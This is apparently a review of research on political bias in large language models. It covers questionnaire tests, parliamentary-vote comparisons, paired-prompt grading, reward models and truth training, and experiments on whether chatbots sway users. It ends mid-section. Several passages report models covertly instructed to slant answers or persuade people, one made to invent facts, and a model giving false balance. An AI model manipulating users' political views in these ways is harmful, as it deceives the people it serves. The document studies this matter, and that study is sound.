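Many studies of LLMs' politics have used questionnaires written for people. The most popular is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, with no neutral option. A formula converts the answers into an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. To test a model, a researcher gives it each proposition with the four options, tells it to pick one, and enters its choices into the formula.

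Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies that gave LLMs the Political Compass Test forced them to choose an answer. The researchers then tested ten models without forcing a choice. Four never gave a usable choice, and even the most compliant model gave none about a quarter of the time. Of 100 unusable answers the researchers read, 63 argued both sides. Forcing a choice therefore hid behaviour that would count as neutral under several definitions.

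Small changes in wording also moved the scores. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question with the same meaning. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" each proposition. When told to "state" its opinion, it scored further left and more libertarian, at −3.2 and −4.4. That gap exceeded the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. The researchers also had two models write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. On roughly a third of the propositions, each model mostly agreed when answering in multiple choice but mostly disagreed when writing free text.

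Those models are long out of date, but work from 2026 suggests that the problem remains. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three political questionnaires ten times each. The scores hardly changed between runs, and on most scales, differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The researchers repeated a standard prompt, so their result shows that randomness in the models' answers adds little noise, but not that a different wording would produce the same score.

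In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the Political Compass Test under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other features. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Option order could matter far more. With the standard order, a model that always picked the first option would score 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end, whatever the propositions said.

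The researchers corrected for option order by reversing the options and answer labels and averaging the results. After averaging, a model that answers at random scores exactly in the centre, so a score near zero may reflect confusion rather than moderation. To distinguish the two, Debevc and colleagues measured the share of individual answers that pointed toward the libertarian left, which would be 50% by chance. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, which scored near the centre, was at 50%, while the largest was at about 70% on both axes. The largest model's lean was therefore consistent across many propositions and not a product of option order.

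A model's score can also move toward the centre when its answers become milder but still favour the same side. When Debevc and colleagues gave the largest Gemma model a centrist role, its use of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" on economic items fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of its economic answers that were left-leaning fell only from 71% to 64%. A researcher who compared only the overall scores could mistake milder answers for a large reduction in bias.

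Stability also varies by model and by issue. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputes, mostly international, using five kinds of prompt. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance stayed the same across the prompts. Changing the language of the question was the most effective way to shift a stance, and models tended to favour the country whose language the researchers used. A test only in English can therefore miss how a model treats the same dispute in another language.

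Even a stable test may measure something other than what its labels suggest. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the Political Compass social axis with a questionnaire that scores attitudes to state authority and cultural progressivism separately. The axis had almost no correlation with authority (0.05) and a fairly strong negative correlation with progressivism (−0.64). A "libertarian" score for an LLM on this test therefore mostly reflects socially progressive answers and is a poor guide to its answers about state authority.

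Some researchers still defend forced-choice tests, largely because they take little compute. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) covers millions of responses and argues that open-ended answers on that scale would have been computationally impractical. It also cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on several questionnaires. These are reasonable grounds for using the tests to compare many models under identical conditions, but much weaker grounds for treating one model's score as a measure of the bias its users encounter, since few users ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire.

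### Comparison with parliamentary votes

Researchers can use voting records to compare models with real parties on real proposals. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and kept the clauses that propose an action. They then told each model to vote for or against each motion or, for the Spanish motions, to vote or abstain.

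The simplest measure is how often an LLM votes with each party. Chen and colleagues also placed the LLMs on a map of European party positions, based on political scientists' ratings of the parties on economics and culture in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, and checked it by leaving out one party at a time. The votes accounted for between 81% and 97% of the variation in the ratings. Applying the same formula to an LLM's votes gave its position on the map.

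The LLMs generally landed in the centre or centre-left and agreed least with right-wing conservative parties. Their exact position depended on the country, so a finding that a model is left of centre is always relative to a particular parliament. In the Netherlands, they were near the centre-left on economics, but on culture they were closer to moderate and mildly traditional parties than to progressive ones. In Norway, they were closer to the core of the progressive bloc.

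Because it uses thousands of motions, this method depends less on one researcher's choice of questions than a 62-item quiz does. But it is still a forced-choice test, and a model that tended to vote "for" whatever it read would get a position on the map that partly reflected which parties support the most motions. The models in the study were mostly small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current chatbots.

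### Paired prompts and the two consistency scores

Paired prompts test equal treatment directly and don't require a model to state an opinion. Anthropic's even-handedness test uses them (see the section on developers' own tests), while OpenAI's test scores each answer separately. Phan and colleagues designed the most detailed paired test among those covered here. It measures what they call covert bias, in which a model takes no open position but treats matching subjects differently. In their example, GPT-5.5 declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered a narrower critique, but answered the same request about Christianity with a list of ten harms.

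They began with 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles on the American left and right, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce. They inserted each subject into five templates:

- write a paragraph describing how good it is;
- give evidence that it is good;
- say how good it is;
- say how good it is, without holding back;
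- argue that it is good.

Each template also has versions with "bad", "right" and "wrong" in place of "good". Fifty pairs, five templates and four words make 1,000 pairs of requests, so a model writes 2,000 answers.

An LLM grader then compares the two answers in each pair, using a list of 38 slanting techniques in seven categories, ranging from the selection of facts to double standards of proof. Examples include writing that allies "noted" something but opponents "claimed" it, and adopting one side's name for a policy, such as "death tax" for an inheritance tax. The grader scores each pair 0 for no bias, 1 for slight bias or 2 for frequent or obvious bias. These scores are used to calculate Sentiment Consistency, which measures how similar a model's tone and framing are across opposing topics.

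A separate instruction has the grader judge each answer by itself for Helpfulness Consistency, which measures how fully a model answers requests about both sides. An answer gets 0 if it is unhelpful, 1 if partly helpful and 2 if helpful. Refusals, moralising and heavy caveats lower the score, and specific evidence raises it. As percentages, the two scores work out as:

Sentiment Consistency = 100 × (1 − average bias score ÷ 2)

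Helpfulness Consistency = 100 × (average helpfulness score ÷ 2)

An invented example shows why Phan and colleagues use both. Two models each answer four pairs of requests. The hedging model answers every request with the same polite remarks that the issue is complex and people disagree. The agreeable model writes whatever the user wants and uses loaded phrases, such as citing "leading experts" for gun control and appealing to "real Americans" for gun rights.

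| Invented model | Bias scores for the four pairs | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness scores for the eight answers | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 87.5% | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 12.5% |
| Agreeable | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 12.5% | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 93.75% |

A tester who used only the Sentiment Consistency score would choose the hedging model, which is useless, and one who used only Helpfulness Consistency would choose the propagandist. Averaging the two scores, as Phan and colleagues do in their overall comparison, also hides the problem, because both imaginary models average near 50%.

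The agreeable model's low Sentiment Consistency score depends on the grader being told to look for differences between the two answers. If the model had slanted both essays in the same way, the grader could have called the pair symmetrical. Phan and colleagues expect uncritical agreement to score badly because each answer is manipulative in its own direction, but the scale measures asymmetry.

Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency averages helpfulness across all requests rather than comparing the two sides. A model that helps fully with every left-wing request and refuses every right-wing one would average 1 out of 2, or 50%, the same as a model that is half-helpful to everybody. The first model's bias would appear only in its Sentiment Consistency, so the two scores should be read together.

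The scores also depend on how neutrality is defined. A model that responds to "argue that gun control is good" with a balanced list of pros and cons gets 0 for helpfulness, because it did not do what the user asked. Fisher and colleagues would classify the same answer as reasonable pluralism, one of their approximations of neutrality. A model trained never to take sides could therefore score badly here even if it did well by their standard.

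Choosing the pairs also requires judgment. Few people would object to matching Karl Marx with Adam Smith, but the list also pairs Black Lives Matter with All Lives Matter, and the grocery chain Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. If the evidence against one member of a pair is stronger, two accurate answers will differ in tone and confidence, and a grader looking for asymmetry may record the difference as bias.

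### Problems with the grader

An LLM grader makes it practical to score thousands of long answers, but it may itself be biased. Phan and colleagues repeated their scoring with four graders from different companies and report that the ranking of models held. Their own specially trained model came first every time, but the order of the six unmodified commercial models changed. GPT-5.5 had the highest average of the six when it was the grader and came fourth under each of the other three. The gaps at the top were often only a point or two, so the test can separate very different models more reliably than it can rank similar ones.

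Scores from paired prompts also depend on how the request is worded. Grok 4.3's Sentiment Consistency was 47.2% when Phan and colleagues asked for a paragraph about how good or bad something was, but 7.2% when they asked the model to "tell me". Paired prompts are more realistic than a questionnaire, but they are still subject to the instability that Röttger and colleagues found. How representative an average over five templates is also depends on which templates are used.

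Graders can agree with one another and still misplace the political centre. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested three LLM graders on a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced one. On a scale where 100 is fully left and −100 fully right, the graders gave the balanced answer an average of 15.5, and their scores for it were close together. The graders may share a bias, or the answer may have been less balanced than intended, and one example isn't enough to tell which. If the graders do share a bias, they will mark down balanced models.

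Giving the grader a written definition may do less to correct this than one would expect. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of the two online encyclopedias, had LLMs rate articles using a definition based on Wikipedia's neutrality policy. When the researchers repeated part of the test without the definition, 86% of the ratings were identical. The graders may have already learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training. Or they may have been applying their own standard, in which case an agency that wrote a careful definition could not assume that its grader was using it.

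### False balance

Equal treatment can conflict with accuracy when it leads to false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. On voter identification, for example, a model might give the same space and confidence to the claim that impersonation is widespread as to the finding that it is rare. The answer would look fair to someone comparing word counts, but it would mislead the user about how common impersonation is. The two principles in Trump's order can conflict in the same way, since a model that treats the causes of climate change as an open question might seem nonpartisan without being truthful.

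Fisher and colleagues list false balance among the costs of presenting many viewpoints. They add that the quality of information may differ across the political spectrum, so a model that always represents every side may have to include misinformation. Phan and colleagues include false balance in their list of 38 techniques because it favours the fringe view. Their list also includes the opposite error, presenting one side's opinion as though everyone accepted it. A developer determined to avoid false balance can easily make this second error by treating an unresolved dispute as settled.

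One solution is to apply different definitions of neutrality to different parts of a question. A model can follow the evidence on how common voter impersonation is, and treat both sides equally on whether a small risk of fraud justifies a burden on voters. This works well when people agree on which part is factual. When they don't, someone must still decide what is contested, which is also the weakness of Rozenshtein's standard.

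### Training for truth

The conflict would be deeper if making models more truthful also moved them politically. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found signs that it can in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, which studied reward models. Developers use reward models in post-training to score candidate answers, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. A reward model that prefers left-wing statements could therefore pass that preference on to the main model.

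The researchers began with 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. GPT-3.5 had written the pairs, with instructions to match the two statements in style and length. Three existing reward models trained on people's preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

People's preferences might have been left-leaning, so Fulay and colleagues next trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used base models of three sizes and four collections of true and false statements, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They then tested the reward models on the political pairs. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, the reward model scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap was usually wider for larger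 models.

The researchers checked whether political material in the collections or a shared style could explain the lean. An audit found political material in about 2% of one collection and under 1% of the others, and the researchers had removed it before the training that produced these results. Right-leaning and false statements might also have shared some feature of style, such as the use of words like "not". To test this, they trained a crude model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on the everyday facts, which GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had generated, but not consistently on the other three collections. Style may therefore explain part of the result, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

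The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that truthful models lean left because the left is more often right about the facts, as on climate change. In the truth-trained models, the coefficients Fulay and colleagues report imply a lean on labour unions more than three times as large as the one on climate change. Whether unions are good for the country is largely a question of values, which can't be settled by teaching a model basic science. On taxes and the death penalty, the same models preferred the right-leaning statements.

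Alternatively, the models may have learned an association rather than a political truth. If left-leaning statements more often resemble the prose of textbooks and encyclopedias, a model trained to reward textbook facts might reward those statements too. The crude model would have missed any resemblance subtler than a shared run of a few words. The test statements could also be at fault, since GPT-3.5 wrote them for both sides and may have written the left-leaning ones more carefully. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that generated statements can introduce bias and that their reward models may have learned quirks of the data rather than truth.

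The title of *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim, attributing the lean to alignment, the training meant to make a model's behaviour match human values. The exceptions on taxes and the death penalty count against a strict version of this view, and so does Grok 4.3. When Phan and colleagues had models choose between policy proposals and compared the choices with simulated preferences of American politicians, Grok landed to the right of the scale's midpoint, though well to the left of Mitt Romney. Phan and colleagues take the truthfulness experiment to suggest that developers need to correct political bias after other training, since training for truth will not remove it and may add to it.

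Removing the lean to meet a neutrality rule will make a model less accurate if the lean reflects facts, but a developer can remove it without losing accuracy if it comes from style or flawed test statements. A researcher could find out which is true by training the lean away on one topic at a time and measuring whether the model then made more factual errors. Fulay and colleagues did not attempt this, and a year later *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* still listed the link between political stance and factuality as a subject for future research. Fulay and colleagues also tested only reward models, so their experiment can't show how much of the lean would reach a finished chatbot.

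## Studies of people: whether slant sways them and whether they notice it

To test whether a model's slant changes people's views, researchers have people talk to a model and then compare their views with those of a control group. The results depend heavily on the model's instructions. In some experiments, researchers told the model to persuade people. In others, they secretly told it to lean left or right while it helped with a task. In a few, they didn't assign it a political side, so any influence had to come from the slant it already had.

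Only this last group of studies tests ordinary chatbots directly. Experiments with models instructed to give slanted answers show what a company or government could do on purpose, so they are more relevant to the ban on "intentionally" encoded judgments in Trump's order.

### Models told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which position to argue. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the model moved people 9.4 points toward its assigned position, and 15.2 points if they had disagreed with that position at the start.

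The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. A prompt to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual never added more than one point. The prompt to use facts and evidence also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate with that prompt, compared with 78% with others.

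The errors probably weren't what made people change their minds. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Fact-checking may therefore do little to stop this kind of influence, since a model can persuade people with true claims that all favour one side.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied candidates as well as issues. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that advocated one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, but Lin and colleagues found that they affected candidate preference more than video advertisements typically do. Participants knew that the model would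 try to persuade them (Nature Asia press release, 2025), so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign.

Models can also persuade better than skilled people, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Together, these experiments show how much a developer could sway users with a few hidden lines in a system prompt, if people were willing to discuss politics with the chatbot at length.

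### Models secretly told to lean

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested something closer to the hidden manipulation that supporters of neutrality rules fear. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the US and randomly gave each participant a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The versions differed only in hidden text that the researchers added to each message. Participants did not learn until the end that the model might be biased.

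In one task, participants used the model to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift as Democrats who talked to the neutral one. Republicans who talked to the liberal model had less than half the odds of such a shift as Republicans who talked to the neutral one.

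In the other task, participants acted as a city mayor dividing leftover funds among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and submitted a final version. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for people whose model leaned against their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
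|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Some of these changes could be due to chance or to discussing the budget with any model. Compared with the neutral group, the changes were statistically significant in education and veterans' services for Democrats, and in education and public safety for Republicans. Responses from the three versions of the model used much the same rhetorical techniques but emphasized different considerations. For example, the conservative version's responses put more emphasis on security.

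The experiment was small, used one old model and tested only strong bias. The liberal version took a position on every proposition in the Political Compass Test and the conservative version on 94% of them, while the neutral version declined to take one on 76%. The topics were also obscure, so participants had few opinions to defend. However, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found shifts on defence spending, a much more familiar issue. Its chatbots appealed to values such as national strength and did not say they were trying to persuade.

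### Models with no side to argue

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that ordinary models might sway voters. The researchers recruited 935 registered US voters when Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the presumptive presidential nominees, and had 695 of them discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three tended to favour Biden.

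Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100 points between the candidates to show which way they leaned. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Trump supporters moved from 8.1 to 10.6 and undecided participants from 50 to 54.2, while Biden supporters stayed at 93.1. The researchers also report that Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%, a larger change because this measure counts each person as a whole vote for the candidate they lean toward. An undecided participant who moved from 50 points to 51 would add a full vote to Biden's total.

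People might also have changed their minds just from thinking about politics. To check this, Potter and colleagues had a control group of 240 people write down their thoughts on political topics without using a model. Compared with that group, the models raised Biden's share by 1.5 points (Llama 3) to 2.3 points (GPT-4).

It is less clear that slant caused the shift. Llama 3 gave the most pro-Biden answers but had the smallest effect, while GPT-4 gave the least pro-Biden answers and had the largest. Among undecided participants, more slanted answers were associated with larger shifts toward Biden. Trump supporters showed no such pattern, and some reacted against what they saw as open bias. One wrote that listening to the AI "makes me like Biden even less than before I started."

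The experiment also had no neutral model for comparison. Participants may have changed their views because they learned about the candidates' policies, and a balanced model might have changed their views just as much. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which features of the conversations caused the change.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, included a neutral model, and found no sign that ordinary slant changes opinions. Their 1,523 US participants each considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, a computer randomly assigned them to one of these conditions:

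- a three-minute chat with a model that leaned conservative or liberal on the topic, and that the researchers had told only to stay on topic and behave naturally;
- the same kind of chat, but with a hidden instruction to argue the model's assigned side;
- a chat with a model told to present both sides;
- no chat.

Participants then supported or opposed the proposal. Models with the hidden instruction moved people in both directions, and the instruction added more than 10 percentage points to the models' effect. Without it, the estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points, or an odds ratio of 0.98 (where 1 means no effect), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.17. The interval excludes a ratio of about 1.56, equivalent to the smallest effect that Aldahoul and colleagues had decided before the experiment to treat as meaningful.

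This result deserves more weight than earlier findings from the same project because the researchers registered their analysis in advance and tested it on new participants. The title of an earlier version of the paper described the models as "persuasive even in informational contexts", but the new test did not support that claim. Judging by how the researchers converted their other ratios into percentage points, the interval still allows for a shift of about one point, which could matter in a close election. Potter and colleagues' estimates are only slightly larger, and they concern candidates rather than policies.

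The null result may also have more to do with the models than with people's resistance to slant. Aldahoul and colleagues picked the models for each topic using the models' answers to survey questions, which can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation. When the researchers put 883 real users' political questions to five recent models, a panel of LLM graders classed between 64% and 80% of each model's answers as neutral. The participants may have seen little slant in three minutes, and they probably already had firm views on gun control and immigration. Default slant might have more influence on unfamiliar topics like those in the covenant marriage experiment.

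A neutral model can change opinions too. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 83 people, 31% changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot, compared with 59% after talking to one that always disagreed with them. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the neutral version moved members of both parties to the left on topics that liberals usually support. So a change of opinion after a chat doesn't prove that the model was slanted. To show that a neutrality rule would protect people, an experiment has to compare a slanted model with a neutral one.

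### Lasting effects and everyday use

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after one of their experiments and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they had measured remained after more than a month. The models in both studies were told to persuade. Potter, Fisher, Aldahoul and their colleagues measured opinions only just after the conversation, so their experiments don't show how long a shift from milder or less deliberate slant would last.

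Even a tiny effect could matter if it built up over months of daily use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a stronger version of this scenario in a field experiment. The researchers made one undisclosed change to a chatbot's instructions so that it would argue for political views during ordinary use. After eight weeks, users' views had barely changed.

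The researchers explain that persuasion requires people to receive a message and accept it, and that their chatbot had difficulty achieving either. Many people avoid political content when they have a choice. To have more influence, a company would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue more forcefully. Outsiders could then detect the change by regularly sending the chatbot the same prompts and checking for more politicised answers.

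This is strong evidence that slant in everyday chatbots is not quietly transforming public opinion. If deliberate persuasion over eight weeks did so little, milder and unintended slant would probably do less. The evidence is weaker for people who ask chatbots about politics, because an average over all users could hide a larger effect on them. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, estimates in *AI’s Political Architecture* that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. The experiment also changed only the chatbot's instructions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that special post-training could make a small model considerably more persuasive.

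### How slanted people think models are

People may object to slant even if it doesn't sway them. Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford measured how people perceive it. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed the answers to Americans without naming the models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations in head-to-head comparisons.

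Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, came second, although the company promotes them as unbiased. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

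Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about the size of the slant than about its direction. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats in seven companies' models, but Republicans thought it was stronger. When the researchers repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025, respondents rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models for which Hall reports results by party.

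The questions mostly concern conflicts of values, so people can accept the same facts and still disagree. One asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolition because an execution can't be undone, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Respondents saw this answer as left-leaning. An answer that takes a side on such a question seems likely to favour one party, whatever the facts.

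However, the amount of slant people see also depends on how the researcher asks for the answer. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, re-examines a separate test by *The Washington Post* that limited ChatGPT's answers to 30 words. Removing the limit reduced the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments to 62%, and also removing the rest of the test's system prompt reduced it to 34%. A very short answer has little room for a second argument, so it can exaggerate the slant people would see in ordinary use.

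### What a neutral prompt changed

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to take a neutral stance and had people judge the new answers. Respondents perceived less left-leaning slant, and Polarization Research Lab reports that the change was greatest among Republicans. People rated the neutral answers as higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. They were also more likely to consider using the model, though this increase was modest and came from Republicans.

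The neutral answers used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". On the death penalty, a Google model's answer included strong arguments for both positions and noted that states remain divided. This shows that a short instruction can make answers seem fairer to the public at almost no cost to the developer, but not how much of the improvement came from better arguments and how much from cautious wording. If cautious wording is enough, a developer could improve its ratings without changing the facts and arguments in its model's answers. The next section covers experiments that score neutral prompts in other ways, including with LLM graders, whose ratings Hall says often differ from people's.

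In the late-summer survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than slanted ones, including those slanted toward their own side. If people choose chatbots the same way, competition would reward neutrality more than the Brookings researchers expect. But rating an anonymous answer is different from picking a chatbot to use every day. People may also call an answer slanted because they dislike it, which would produce the same pattern. Some of Potter and colleagues' participants also said they would rather talk to an AI with a point of view.

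### What perceived slant can miss

An answer that looks balanced may still steer people. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, only 54% of participants who talked to a biased model recognised it as biased. Those who did were influenced about as much as those who did not, although Fisher and colleagues caution that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. In Potter and colleagues' study, one participant supported Trump less after a conversation that the participant said "wasn't biased".

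Tone can also disguise disagreement. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) asked participants whether a chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most answered correctly, but they seem to have found disagreement harder to recognise than agreement. The paper suggests that the chatbots' respectful tone may have softened the disagreement. A polite model that always argues for one side could therefore get a better neutrality rating than a blunt one that argues for it occasionally.

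An accurate answer can also look slanted to supporters of the party it contradicts, so ratings like these can't show whether an answer is unfair or just unwelcome. Because Westwood, Grimmer and Hall concentrated on values, their results are little help in estimating how often accurate answers look slanted. Harrison reports that they plan to study questions with clearer facts, and that Hall thinks people may see even a plain statement of facts as biased.

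A developer that trained its model only to improve its ratings could therefore make it less truthful. Hall gives an example from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Adolf Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm. Gemini replied that both were bad and left the choice to the user. Hall would therefore reserve neutrality for questions on which values conflict or the evidence is mixed. His survey can help developers check for neutrality on those questions, but they would need separate accuracy tests for questions on which the evidence is overwhelming.

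Explicit warnings may protect people better than their own suspicions do. *Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which researchers warned people that a model was biased against their party before it tried to correct a misconception. The warnings lowered ratings of the model's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10. People who received the strongest warning wrote longer, more argumentative replies. These results offer some support for disclosure rules, though here the warnings made people resist a correction.

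The same finding suggests a risk in rules that reward the appearance of neutrality. If a model persuades people more easily when they believe it is impartial, a neutral tone could make any remaining slant more persuasive. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same one-sided selection of facts, worded in partisan language for one group and balanced language for the other, and compare how far each group's opinions moved.

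## Experiments that instruct or train a model to be neutral

Researchers have tried to make existing models more neutral by instructing them to be neutral or by training them further. They measure a model's bias before and after adding the instruction or training. Since nothing else changes, they can attribute any difference beyond chance to what they added. These experiments therefore give the clearest evidence on whether developers can reduce bias.

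### Anthropic's even-handedness prompt

On claude.ai, Anthropic starts every conversation with Claude Opus 4.7 with a system prompt that includes a passage on political even-handedness. Programmers who connect to the model directly get it without that prompt. Phan and colleagues sent their 1,000 pairs of requests to Claude directly, then sent them again with Anthropic's published passage in front of each one. They changed the passage only to address the model as "you". GPT-5.5 graded both sets of answers.

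| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| With the prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

With the prompt, Claude's tone and framing became more alike across the two sides. On the grader's bias scale from 0 to 2, the average score for a pair fell from about 1.21 to 0.98. Helpfulness fell by almost the same amount, so the average of the two scores barely moved. The main change was that many answers the grader had rated fully helpful became partly helpful, rather than becoming refusals.

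The wording of the prompt explains much of this. Anthropic tells Claude to give the best case that a position's defenders would make, and to decline only for very extreme positions. Claude must also present the case as other people's and end with opposing perspectives or disputes about the evidence. The helpfulness grader allows one brief caveat but lowers the score if an answer discusses the other side at length. A user who asks for an argument for gun control gets the argument followed by objections, and the grader can take off a point for the objections. This ending probably also raises Sentiment Consistency, because both answers in a pair are now more detached in tone.

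Whether the last paragraph is useful depends on why the user asked. A speechwriter will have to delete it, while someone who is curious about gun control may be glad of it. The flat average reflects a disagreement between Anthropic and the test's designers about what a neutral model should do with a one-sided request, not a lack of effect from the prompt.

Phan and colleagues conclude that prompting alone does not remove covert bias, and the average pair's score, which was near 1, supports that conclusion. But they tested only one prompt on one model, and Anthropic had not written the prompt for their test. A different instruction might do better, such as one that requires matching language and standards of proof on both sides but no counterargument at the end.

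### Asking for one paragraph from each side

An instruction can also dictate the form of the answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* tested this with 200 questions on 20 contested US policy issues, adapted from Reddit posts that ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 answered each question in its usual way, then again under an instruction to write one short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. For comparison, it also wrote answers that argued only one side. More than 7,400 Americans, who did not know which model or instruction had produced the answers, rated them on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

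| GPT 5.4's answer | Approval from people on the conservative side of the issue | Approval from people on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One paragraph from each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The instruction cut the gap in approval from 0.12 to 0.01. Most of the change came from people on the conservative side, who approved of the balanced answers more than the usual ones, while people on the liberal side approved of them slightly less. Each side liked the balanced answers only about 0.06 less than answers that argued its own view, so a company could adopt this format without displeasing many partisans.

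Approval fell much more on a few issues. On abortion, people on the conservative side gave the balanced answers 26% less approval than answers that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, approval among people on the liberal side was 14% lower. Every balanced answer gave each side a paragraph, so the paper attributes these losses to people who objected to seeing the other view at all. Strong dislike of the balanced answers was rare, at 4% of ratings compared with 7% for the models' usual answers. The people who did dislike them complained more often that they were unclear or that they treated unequal sides as equals, as when one participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

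Presenting both sides helped here but lowered Claude's helpfulness score because the two tests used different kinds of requests. Most Reddit users were asking about an issue, even if angrily, while Phan and colleagues asked for a case for or against something. A rule of always giving both sides would suit the first kind of request better than the second. It could also produce false balance on questions of fact, which the approval study left out.

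### Models and languages where instructions do less

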